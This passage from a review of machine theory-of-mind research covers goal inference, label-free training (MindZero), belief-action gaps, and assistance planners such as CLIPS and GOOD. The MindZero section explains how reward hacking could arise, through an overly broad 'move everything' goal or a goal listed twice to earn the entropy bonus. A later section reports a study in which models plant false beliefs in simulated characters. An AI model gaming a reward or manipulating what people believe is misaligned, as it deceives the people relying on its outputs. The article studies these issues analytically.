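The hybrids do worse in the grid world, where a person wants to put two colored objects next to each other and the observer must choose between two possible targets. Gemini 3 Flash gets 68.0 percent right alone, 64.0 percent with ThoughtTracing and 47.0 percent with AutoToM. GPT-5.2 improves from 50.7 to 57.3 percent with either method, while Gemini 3 Pro gets 83.7 percent alone. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models working alone saw a picture, while the hybrid methods got a list of coordinates and a text map.

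Still, coordinates ought to be enough to infer the goal. In one example, a person going to pick up either a yellow star or a red one starts seven steps from the yellow star and five from the red. After four moves, she is three steps from the yellow star and still five from the red. With no obstacle in the way, all four moves were useful if she wanted the yellow star and wasted if she wanted the red one. At β = 1, four wasted steps put the odds at roughly 55 to 1 in favor of yellow. A planner can count those steps exactly, so there is little reason here to ask a language model how likely each move was.

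## Can a model be trained to infer goals without being told the right answers?

A model usually learns a task from many cases paired with the correct answers. Recordings of people's everyday behavior are easy to collect, but they rarely show what those people were trying to do. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that real behavioral data contain no correct answers about beliefs and desires.

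Annotators hired to watch the recordings have to guess users' goals too, so their labels can be wrong. Two annotators saw a user book a truck with 12-inch wheels, and both wrongly wrote that the user wanted the cheapest one. A model trained on their answers would learn the same mistake. Asking people to explain themselves as they act, as the novices in *GUIDE* did, gives better answers, but it is slow and may change how they behave.

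The right answers are known for invented stories, since whoever writes a story decides what its characters believe. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) used such stories for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a program rewards the good ones. A model with seven billion parameters trained this way scored 84.5 percent on Hi-ToM, a test about what characters think other characters think, compared with 69.0 percent for GPT-4o. But a model can also earn these rewards by learning how the stories are put together. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) concludes that what small models learn this way doesn't carry over to other tests.

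MindZero (Zhang et al., 2026) trains a model with reinforcement learning, without giving it any correct answers. It rewards the model for proposing goals that would explain a person's actions.

### Ten guesses about a plate

Suppose a woman in a simulated apartment takes a plate from a kitchen cabinet. The language model being trained reads a description of the rooms, their contents and her actions so far. It lists ten goals she might have, such as putting two plates and two forks on the kitchen table, and gives each a probability.

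A separate program, the scorer, then estimates how likely her actions would be under each goal. In the household experiments, the scorer is Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that also rates how plausible each goal is on its own. In a simpler grid world, the scorer is a planner. The scorer stays fixed throughout training, as Zhang and colleagues note in their conference slides.

The model writes 32 lists for each scene, and each list gets a reward. Training makes lists with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. After training, the model writes its list in a single pass without the scorer.

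The reward for a list is

R = Σ qᵢ × [ln P(actions | goalᵢ) + ln P(goalᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ × ln qᵢ

where qᵢ is the probability that the model gave to goal i. The bracket contains the logarithms of the likelihood and the prior, the two quantities that Bayes' rule multiplies. The last part is an entropy bonus, which is zero when the model puts everything on one goal and largest when it spreads its probability evenly.

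For example, a list might have only two goals, setting the table and putting things in the fridge, each with a prior of 0.5. The scorer gives the woman's actions a probability of 0.6 if she is setting the table and 0.2 if she is putting things in the fridge. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.3 and 0.1, so by Bayes' rule the probability that she is setting the table is 0.75. The table shows what the model would earn for three different answers.

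| Probability given to setting the table | Likelihood and prior | Entropy bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −1.20 | 0 | −1.20 |
| 0.75 | −1.48 | 0.56 | −0.92 |
| 0.50 | −1.75 | 0.69 | −1.06 |

The reward is highest when the model assigns setting the table a probability of 0.75, the answer that Bayes' rule gives. Without the bonus, the model would get the highest reward by assigning it all the probability, even if the evidence favored it only slightly. The reward also grows when the list includes more goals that explain the actions well, which encourages the model to look for them.

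However, the formula doesn't penalize repetition, even though the household prompt includes an instruction to give diverse goals. A model that lists "setting the table" twice, with a probability of 0.5 each time, gets the full bonus of 0.69 without giving any alternative. Its reward would be −0.51, higher than the reward in any row of the table.

### Move everything

The prior is meant to block another shortcut, which is to propose that the woman's goal is to move every object in the apartment. That goal fits whatever she picks up, so a language model acting as scorer might give her action a probability of 0.9 under it. On likelihood alone, this goal scores −0.11, higher than the −0.51 for setting the table.

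A mistake like this spoils only one answer in a hybrid method, but it does more damage in training. The same answer is rewarded in every scene, so the model learns to give it every time. This is called *reward hacking*. If the scorer gives the goal of moving everything a prior of 0.001, that goal's score drops to −7.0, well below the −1.20 for setting the table.

In the grid world, a person always wants to put two of eight objects side by side, so there are 28 possible goals and none is overly broad. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each goal the same prior.

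### Better than its own scorer

Zhang and colleagues first tested MindZero on questions with two possible answers. For the grid world, they trained on 2,400 questions and tested on 300 others. For *MMToM-QA*, the benchmark where a person searches an apartment, they built 4,866 training questions from its separate training episodes.

| | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world: Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.7 | 95.0 |
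| Grid world: Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.3 | 92.3 |
| Household: Llama 3.2 3B | 34.8 | 77.8 |
| Household: Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3 | 76.2 |
| Household: Qwen3-4B | 42.8 | 72.7 |

In the grid world, both trained models beat Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 83.7 percent, the highest of the large models. In the household, the best trained model did slightly better than GPT-5.2 with thinking and slightly worse than AutoToM running on Gemini 3 Flash. The trained model used about 4.4 trillion operations per question, roughly a ninetieth of what AutoToM used with Qwen3-235B.

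The trained household models also beat Qwen3-235B, the model that scored them, even when Qwen3-235B used AutoToM. Judging whether an action fits a stated goal is apparently easier than finding the goal, and some of the scorer's errors may cancel out over thousands of examples.

The gains look larger than they are because every model started below 50 percent, the score expected from guessing. The untrained models either followed a misleading rule or often failed to give a usable answer, and correcting that alone would raise their scores considerably. Unlike the large models, the trained models had also practiced on the same kind of question in the same simulated world.

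### A helper that keeps changing direction

A harder test is to help someone while she is still working. At every step, the model lists possible goals with their probabilities, and a planner chooses the helper's next move by weighing how useful that move would be under each goal. Zhang and colleagues measured the speedup, which is the time the task takes without help divided by the time with help, minus 1. If a task takes 60 steps without help and 50 with it, the speedup is 20 percent.

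The 4B models in the table are both versions of Qwen3. The 8B model is Qwen3-VL in the grid world and Llama 3.1 in the household.

| | Grid world: speedup (%) | Household: speedup (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4B model, untrained | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 4B model with MindZero | 23.0 | 19.1 |
| 8B model, untrained | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| 8B model with MindZero | 24.5 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.0 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
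| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0 | 17.7 |

The large models ran with thinking turned off because the helper had to decide in real time. The results therefore don't show how well GPT-5.2 could infer these goals with more time to reason.

In the grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash changed their predictions so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked up an object before the task ended. But the comparison is unfair to them, because only MindZero's prompt said that the person always fetches the closer of her two objects first, which was true of the simulated person. If she walks to the third-closest of the eight objects, this hint narrows the objects she might put it beside from seven to the five that are farther away. Giving GPT-5.2 the same hint would show how much of the 23 points came from training.

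The household results are closer, and MindZero's 1.4-point lead over Gemini 3 Flash comes from only 16 test episodes with three runs each. Zhang and colleagues say they used different apartments for training and testing, but their appendix lists Apartment 3 in both sets. The stronger result is that a four-billion-parameter model gained nearly 17 points from training and roughly matched a leading commercial model.

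Training helped Llama 3.2 3B much less, with a speedup of only 4.3 percent. The model couldn't write its hypotheses in the required format, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on lists written by the untrained Llama 3.1 8B. It learned the format, but apparently also learned to guess as poorly as the lists did. The 3B model had the best household score on two-choice questions, so a high score there didn't mean that it could come up with possible goals itself.

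Removing the prior from Qwen3-4B's training lowered the speedup only slightly, to 17.0 percent. Using only one hypothesis at each step lowered it to 10.3 percent, and removing the entropy bonus lowered it to 5.2 percent. The last two changes make the helper commit to a goal too early. If it decides after the first plate that the woman is filling the dishwasher, it starts carrying plates away from the table she is trying to set.

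### Twelve students

Zhang and colleagues also had 12 students at Johns Hopkins University do four of the household tasks through a computer interface. The students worked alone or with the untrained Qwen3-4B, its MindZero version, or Gemini 3 Flash. The average speedups were 2.6 percent for the untrained model, 19.7 percent for MindZero and 23.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

The difference between MindZero and Gemini 3 Flash was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), but this doesn't show that they are equally good. The standard errors were more than 6 points, and a study this small could easily miss a real difference of 4 points. The benefit of training is clearer. In one task, students needed 47 steps alone, 58 with the untrained model, and 44 with MindZero.

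This is better evidence than the simulated tests because no planner chose the students' actions. But the researchers assigned the goals, which were of the same types as in training, and none of the students changed their minds about what to cook.

### Learning from one's own behavior

An artificial agent's own goals are already available to it, so they can serve as the correct answers in training. *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train agents that play together in the strategy game StarCraft, without a language model. Each agent learns to recover its own goals and beliefs from a record of its actions. As a check, the program feeds the recovered goals and beliefs back into the agent's decision procedure and measures whether it produces the same actions. The agent then applies what it has learned to its teammates' actions.

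This works only if the teammates act somewhat as the agent would. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this condition. The agent predicts what it would do under each candidate goal and measures the error against what the teammate did. The margin is the smallest gap between the error for the true goal and the error for any other goal. If the mismatch between the two agents' behavior is less than half the margin, the goal with the smallest error is the true one. With a margin of 1, this guarantee holds for a mismatch of 0.4 but not for 0.6.

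In one test, Wang and colleagues replaced an agent in a trained team with one from a separate training run and allowed a little more training. Their teams' median win rate averaged 62.7 percent over eight maps, compared with 25.9 percent for MARIE, which trains the whole team together. But winning is only indirect evidence that the agents inferred each other's goals correctly, and the replacement agents had been trained by the same method as their teammates. People differ from one another far more than these agents do. An observer who always plans ahead, for example, would misread the woman who walked to the locked storeroom without its key, because he would never do that himself.

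### The café she stopped visiting

Other researchers train models on correct answers from a simulator. This approach goes back to ToMnet, a neural network that Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced in 2018. ToMnet learned to predict an agent's actions from its past behavior, but nobody could tell from the network's internal numbers what beliefs or desires it had inferred.

Doering and colleagues model tastes and beliefs explicitly. Their simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, for example to eat or attend a class. Each pedestrian has fixed tastes and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. The network estimates a pedestrian's tastes from ten earlier trips, and estimates which places she thinks are closed by comparing those trips with five recent ones. If she used to visit a café often and has stopped, she probably thinks it has closed. The network then predicts her destination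 from these estimates and her path so far.

With half of the path visible, the network predicted the right destination 36.3 percent of the time, compared with 34.8 percent for a Bayesian inverse planner and about 4 percent for guessing. With the whole path visible, the planner reached 93.1 percent and the network 55.6 percent. The planner uses the fact that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route, so a complete path leaves little doubt about their destination. The network averages over all the steps, which reduces the influence of the last and most informative one.

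Beliefs were hard to learn even when the network was trained on the correct answers. Its combined score for precision and recall was 33.3 percent when identifying the places a pedestrian thought were closed, and removing beliefs from the network barely affected its predictions of the destination. Researchers can edit the network's estimates of a pedestrian's desires and beliefs to predict what she would do if they were different. Changing her preference to another type of place raised the probability of those places by 34 percentage points on average, but marking her destination as closed lowered its probability by only 1.5 points.

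The pedestrians' tastes never change, so the network can safely treat a lasting change in their habits as a change in belief. The task would be even harder with real people, because someone who stops going to a café may no longer like the coffee.

### Right answers from a benchmark

Some video datasets already include answers written by people. In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) trained two video-language models on one of these, IntentQA, a set of short videos with questions about people's intentions and five possible answers to each. The first model learns to propose possible answers, and the second learns to choose the one that best explains the video. Rahimi and colleagues compare this with forward and inverse reasoning in people, who may imagine what someone could want and then work backward from what she did.

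The second model chose the right answer 79.9 percent of the time on the validation set and 85.2 percent on the test set. People scored 78.5 percent on the test set, and the best earlier system scored 57.6 percent. These scores come from choosing among five options supplied by the dataset, so they don't show whether the first model can propose good options.

The results were much weaker when the models had to supply the options themselves. Rahimi and colleagues scored the answers on how many words they shared with the correct ones and how similar they were in meaning. On the test set, the two-stage method scored 19.2 percent for shared words and 34.7 percent for meaning, while an untrained Qwen3-VL model with four billion parameters scored 19.8 and 41.0 percent. A model trained to answer directly scored lower than the two-stage method for shared words, at 13.2 percent. Rahimi and colleagues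 suggest that the options let a model take shortcuts that don't work when the options are removed.

### When the best explanation is false

MindZero can use unannotated recordings, which makes it the most promising of these methods for everyday behavior. But its reward measures only how well a goal explains the actions, and a goal the person never had can explain them well, as in the truck example. There, a wish for 12-inch wheels and a wish for the lowest price explain the actions equally well. Only the prior distinguishes them, so a model trained this way would learn to favor price. No number of similar bookings would change that, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave about preferences in general.

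Training without answers has caused problems in other fields, including mathematics, where some methods reward a model for confidence or for agreeing with its own most common answer. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026) warns that rewarding confidence can reinforce wrong answers, especially in weak models. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that training succeeds at first and then collapses when the reward comes from the model itself. MindZero is less exposed to these problems because its reward depends on what a person did and on a scorer that the model can't change.

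However, the model also learns the scorer's assumptions. Suppose the scorer overestimates how consistently people act in the earlier example of someone who takes three steps toward the kitchen and may want coffee. The correct probability of coffee is 0.93, but the answer with the highest reward is above 0.999, so the model will learn to be that confident. In a hybrid method, researchers could find the faulty likelihoods and correct them. Training builds those likelihoods into the model, so researchers would have to adjust its final probabilities or train it again.

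False beliefs raise the same problem. A scorer that doesn't account for them, as GPT-4 may not have in LAIP, will steer the model away from the right answer. In MindZero's household assistance, each hypothesis includes a task, some objects and a destination, but not the person's beliefs. The grid world is fully visible, so it doesn't involve false beliefs about where things are. Zhang and colleagues report only a combined score on *MMToM-QA*, so it is unclear whether training helped in false-belief cases.

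People also still supply the possible goals. The household prompt lists five types of task, 11 types of object and five destinations. If a woman were hiding a birthday present, the model couldn't express her goal and would confidently attribute her behavior to a different one.

A modest number of known goals would be enough to check whether a trained model's probabilities are accurate, even if it were far too few to train one. To check inferences about beliefs, Doering and colleagues suggest using public events with known times. If a transit operator announces at noon that a station has closed, a good model should infer from travelers' routes that before noon they expected the station to be open, and that afterward many of them no longer did.

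## Does a correct inference lead to useful help?

An assistant that has worked out what someone wants still has to choose how to help. In MindZero's household tests, a planner made that choice using probabilities from the language model. When a language model chooses the action itself, it may not act on what it can say about the other person.

In the position paper *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish *literal theory of mind*, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional theory of mind*, the ability to adapt one's actions to others. They argue that most benchmarks measure only the literal kind. This limitation matters less when psychologists test people, because someone who can predict a friend's next move will normally act on the prediction. Language models do so less consistently, a problem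 that the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a gap between knowing and doing.

### Paper against rock

Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. If the opponent always plays rock, the model should soon settle on paper. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. *Regret* is the shortfall from always winning, so random play, which averages 0, has a regret of 1 point per round. The table shows the regret of the models' actual play and the regret they would have had if they had always made the best reply to their own predictions.

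| | Correct predictions of the opponent's move (%) | Regret if it had acted on them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled 32B | 63.7 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 nearly always predicted the opponent's move, yet it played about as badly as random play. A simple program that counted the opponent's moves and tried out replies lost very few points.

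Even telling a model the opponent's next move in rock-paper-scissors didn't ensure that it chose the winning move. Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.21 when it reasoned step by step and 0.24 when the prompt included the opponent's next move. When that second prompt left out the record of earlier rounds, regret rose to 1.28, worse than random play. The model had apparently been repeating whatever had won before, without working out which move would beat the opponent's.

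The 97 percent accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had the models continue the text, and after 50 rocks in a row the next word is easy to guess without considering the opponent. When they asked Mixtral for the prediction in a question instead, its accuracy fell to 60 percent. With step-by-step reasoning it fell to 34 percent, about the same as guessing. Part of the gap therefore comes from the difference between continuing a pattern and answering a question.

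DeepSeek's distilled model, the only reasoning model in the table, had the opposite problem. It played slightly better than the simple program but predicted the opponent's move only 64 percent of the time. It also played worse against an opponent whose moves depended on the model's previous move, with a regret of 0.91.

Riemer and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that playing each move a third of the time is the game's equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. They accept this for games among ideal players, but an assistant deals with people, who have habits it could adapt to. The second is that some systems only offer insights and leave the decisions to people. They agree that literal theory of mind can be enough for such a system, though it would not be enough for a household robot.

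### Ask, tell or pass

Newer models do much better when they have to act on what others know. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested 28 models released since May 2024 on a text game. The player is in a room with a teammate and some opponents. They watch objects go in and out of containers, and sometimes one of them leaves and misses a change. At the end, someone has to name what is in one container, and a correct answer earns that person's team a point. Before that, the player can pass without a penalty, or give up half a point to tell someone the answer or ask someone for it.

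Suppose the teammate has to answer. If the player tells her what is in the container, the team gets one point and loses half a point, for a net score of 0.5. If the player passes, the team gets *p* points on average, where *p* is the probability that she already has the right answer. So telling her is worthwhile only if *p* is below one half. If she saw the last change herself, telling her lowers the team's score from 1 to 0.5.

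Without reasoning first, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent models matched people at judging what others knew, but failed when the player itself had missed something and needed to ask. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at everything. Reasoning helped most when models had to withhold the answer. Without it, they tended to give the answer even to opponents or to people who already knew it.

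The ten human players came from online groups interested in AI alignment, and Ackerman uses their scores only to show that the game is clear and playable. The weakness in self-knowledge is serious for an assistant, because an assistant that doesn't recognize what it has missed won't ask about it.

A model can also influence what people believe by changing what they see. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues asked models to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending characters from room to room. For example, a model could make Sally believe that a marble is in a box by putting it there while she is in the room. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 percent of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its performance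 varied more with the context than theirs did.

All the models, like the people, were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign for safety, but it may only mean that false beliefs take more planning, since something usually has to change after the person has left the room. In both this study and Ackerman's game, the model is given its goal at the start. The results therefore show that recent models can act on what others believe, but not that they can infer a goal and then help with it.

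### The cabinet number

Models do much worse when they have to work together over many steps. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of two to four agents, usually three, in a simulated household. Each agent has private information, can enter only some of the rooms, and can send only a few messages. The benchmark includes only tasks that the agents could complete when they all had the full information. At the end of each task, the agents also answer questions about what their teammates know.

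The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded. The last row averages all seven models in the study.

| | Standard: tasks | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

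Juneja and colleagues emphasize that no model completed any hard task in all three attempts, while the models answered 45 percent of the belief questions correctly. This comparison uses a stricter measure for action than for belief. But the gap is still large when both are scored on single attempts, with 5 percent of tasks completed and 45 percent of belief questions answered correctly.

On the standard tasks, though, there was no gap on average, and both Gemini models were better at completing tasks than at answering questions about them. The way the researchers generated the tasks may explain some of the difference between the hard and standard tasks. Leading models had failed to complete 90 percent of the examples given to the program that wrote the hard tasks, compared with 80 percent for the standard tasks. The researchers didn't select for difficult belief questions in the same way.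 The hard tasks therefore show that models can answer questions about their teammates and still fail to work with them, but not how often this happens in ordinary tasks.

Of 40 failures that the researchers examined, 37 were breakdowns in coordinating who knew what. In one, an agent knew which cabinet the team needed but sent its number only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong cabinet. In another, an agent kept asking a partner to do something in a room the partner couldn't enter.

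### A better move than the one it made

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looks inside models for the point where this goes wrong. It uses *linear probes*, simple programs trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B repeatedly played a game with two possible moves against an opponent with fixed habits. The probes estimated those habits from the model's activity just before each move, and their estimates were usually more accurate than the model's answers when asked about the habits.

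The best move given each estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. Llama's payoffs were only 34 percent of the way from random to optimal. Writing the estimate into the prompt changed what the models did but didn't reliably improve their play.

Some of this has causes other than a failure to use beliefs. In the sample prompt, move B scores more than move A whatever the opponent does (9.6 points instead of 4.2, or 7.9 instead of 4.4), yet in the record, the player chose A in at least two of eight rounds. With randomly drawn payoffs, a player has such a dominant move in about half of all games. The right answer in those games doesn't depend on beliefs about the opponent, so a model that plays them badly has failed to compare four numbers. The prompt also told the models to reply with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing.

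Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured what happens when a model does reason. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moves around a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The beliefs in this study are about the agent's own position, the key and the door, not about another person. The researchers define the gap as

gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

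with both values calculated from the beliefs that their probes recovered. The average gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it. The recovered beliefs became less certain over the same period, so a clearer picture of the grid doesn't explain the improvement.

However, the exact sizes of these gaps are doubtful. Okcu and colleagues used the agent's moves to infer how much it valued each position, but the resulting model predicted only 29 percent of new moves before reasoning and 45 percent after, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four directions. Their simplest evidence is three cases in which the agent walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that its path was blocked.

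### Which red door?

One solution is to leave the choice of action to a planner. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, do this with a system called CLIPS. It assumes that the person has a plan for both herself and the assistant. She carries out her part and gives an instruction that mentions some of the plan. A planner scores how well her actions fit each possible goal, and a language model scores how likely she would be to describe the plan in those words. In simplified form:

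P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal)

The assistant doesn't count its own actions as evidence of the person's goal. If it did, an assistant that had not moved yet might treat its inaction as part of the person's plan and conclude that she wanted something she could get without help.

CLIPS then chooses the help with the lowest expected cost, adding up over all the goals she might have:

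expected cost of help = Σ P(goal | actions, words) × cost of reaching that goal with this help

In one test problem, a player looking for a gem asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. Only Door 3 gives access to both the blue and green gems. Suppose that Door 2 leads only to the blue gem, by a shorter route, and that the three gems in the table are equally likely at first. The numbers are illustrative.

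| Gem | P(actions) | P(words) | Posterior | Steps left with Door 2 open | Steps left with Door 3 open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 6 | 8 |
| Green | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 14 | 7 |
| Yellow | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 10 | 10 |

Her actions fit the blue and yellow gems equally well, but she would have little reason to mention a red door if she wanted the yellow one. The blue gem is therefore the most likely goal, and Door 2 is the best door for reaching it. But the expected number of steps is 9.2 with Door 2 and 7.7 with Door 3, so CLIPS opens Door 3. Opening Door 2 saves two steps if she wants the blue gem and adds seven if she wants the green one, so it is better only if blue is more than 3.5 times as likely as green.

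Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 such problems and had 100 people judge 15 each. The table shows precision and recall for the keys and doors chosen, and its last column shows the correlation with people's choices of how to help.

| | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
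| CLIPS, words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS, actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

CLIPS was better than the average person at choosing how to help. The words-only version gave the true goal a probability of 0.55, but nine out of ten of its choices were right. The same key is often useful for several gems, so an assistant can help well without knowing which gem the player wants.

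CLIPS also did well in a simulated household. In one example, someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives". The person doesn't say how many, but the plates suggest three of each. Across 25 household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 when it used only the words and 0.25 when it used only the actions.

GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did little better than guessing among four gems. But it saw only the last frame of each animation, while people saw all of it, and the researchers took a single answer per problem. It is also a much older model than those in Ackerman's game, so its scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do. The time savings from CLIPS also call for caution, because the researchers measured them with a simulated person who follows a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes people do.

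### The soup on the counter

CLIPS can't ask which door the player means. Its method of evaluating actions also assumes, in effect, that the goal will become clear after the next step, so it gives no weight to using a step to find out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that future versions should plan ahead to gather information, including by asking questions.

To see when a question is worth asking, suppose a woman takes a pot of soup out of the fridge and leaves it on the counter. An assistant thinks there is an 80 percent chance that she is throwing the soup out and a 20 percent chance that she is keeping it for lunch. Emptying and washing the pot would save her two minutes in the first case, but in the second she would need 30 minutes to make more soup. Asking her takes half a minute. If the assistant waits, it will soon see her reach for the bin or a bowl, but by then it can save her only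 one minute.

| | Throwing it out (minutes saved) | Keeping it (minutes saved) | Expected minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the pot now | 2 | −30 | −4.4 |
| Wait and see | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Ask | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.1 |

Acting on the likeliest goal is the worst option here, even though the assistant would be right four times out of five. In general, asking is better than acting immediately when

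probability of being wrong × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

With these numbers, the assistant should empty the pot without asking only if it is more than 98 percent sure. If a mistake lost her just one minute, acting now would be best, saving 1.4 minutes on average. If she were on the phone and a question took up a full minute of her time, waiting would be best.

The calculation depends on an accurate probability. Suppose the assistant overestimates how consistently people act and puts the chance that she is throwing out the soup at 99 percent instead of 80. Emptying the pot then appears to save 1.7 minutes, compared with 1.5 for asking, so the assistant empties it without asking, and one time in five it throws away soup she wanted to keep. Language models can make hybrid methods overconfident, which is most harmful when a mistake is hard to undo.

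### A cake for twelve

A question is also useful when the assistant doesn't have the right goal on its list. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, consider a shopper who starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows it down to a vanilla cake for 12 people, and then adds that it mustn't contain dairy. She may not have thought about dairy until the assistant asked. Their method, GOOD, uses a language model to add and remove goals during the conversation, whereas CLIPS needs a fixed list of goals from the start.

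One version of GOOD has the language model compare sets of goals two at a time and say which is more likely. The winner gets two points toward its wins and the loser two toward its losses. If the sets are equally likely, both get a win, and if they are equally unlikely, both get a loss. For a set with *w* wins and *l* losses,

mean = w / (w + l)

variance = w × l / ((w + l)² × (w + l + 1))

A set with four wins and one loss has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.027. With eight wins and two losses, the mean is the same but the variance is 0.015. The program treats a set of goals as ready to act on if its mean is high enough and its variance low enough. It also passes the list of sets that fall short to the language model, which can then continue the conversation about them.

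This is a reasonable way to notice uncertainty, but it has two weaknesses. The thresholds don't depend on how harmful a mistake would be, so the same level of confidence is enough to put sugar in a basket or to delete a file. The variance can also fall just because the language model has made more comparisons, even if the shopper has said nothing new.

In a separate test with 30 multiple-choice questions, the comparisons picked the right answer every time when it was among 20 candidates. Asking GPT-5.4 mini for the most likely candidate worked 59 percent of the time. When a language model had to generate the candidates, the accuracy of the comparisons fell to 33 percent, about the same as answering without the method. As with *IntentVLM*, choosing from a good list of candidates was much easier than generating one.

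In the main tests, language models played the users in shopping, household and coding tasks, and other language models graded the results. At least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that used only the conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost. Human raters ranked the methods in much the same order on the parts they checked. But simulated users may be clearer about what they want than real shoppers are, and they don't get annoyed by questions.

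### Two views of one building

In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) tested real people working with a physical robot arm. The person and the robot build a small structure from nine colored pieces. Each partner has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from one side, and the structure has to match both pictures.

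The robot starts with four candidate pictures for the person, each with probability 0.25. It updates these probabilities much as LAIP does, using GPT-5.4 nano as the language model. But it also talks with the person and uses its estimate to plan its own moves. An ordinary program checks that each move is physically possible.

Five graduate students built with three versions of the robot. The first version inferred the person's picture, the second used the same language model without that inference, and the third used a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation.

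| | Average steps | Trust afterward |
|---|---|---|
| With goal inference | 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Without goal inference | 6.4 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 57.1 |

All five people finished the structure with both language-model robots. Four gave up on the third robot in frustration, so its average includes unfinished attempts. The inference seems to have saved about one step, but with five people this could easily be chance. The inference also had little time to help, because the robot updated its estimate only every second turn and usually finished after two updates.

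The simulations suggest that the people did much of the coordinating. Two language-model players succeeded together in only six of ten attempts, yet every person managed to finish with the language-model robot. The reinforcement-learning policy was nearly useless with a person, although two copies of it always succeeded together, in five steps on average.

A wrong move is easy to correct in this task. Removing a piece and placing another might take two turns, so if asking a question takes half a turn, the robot should place a piece without asking whenever it is more than 75 percent sure. The robot can already ask for clarification, but its confidence doesn't determine when it asks. Mangalindan and colleagues leave using confidence in this way to future work, along with checking whether the robot's probabilities are accurate enough to rely on.
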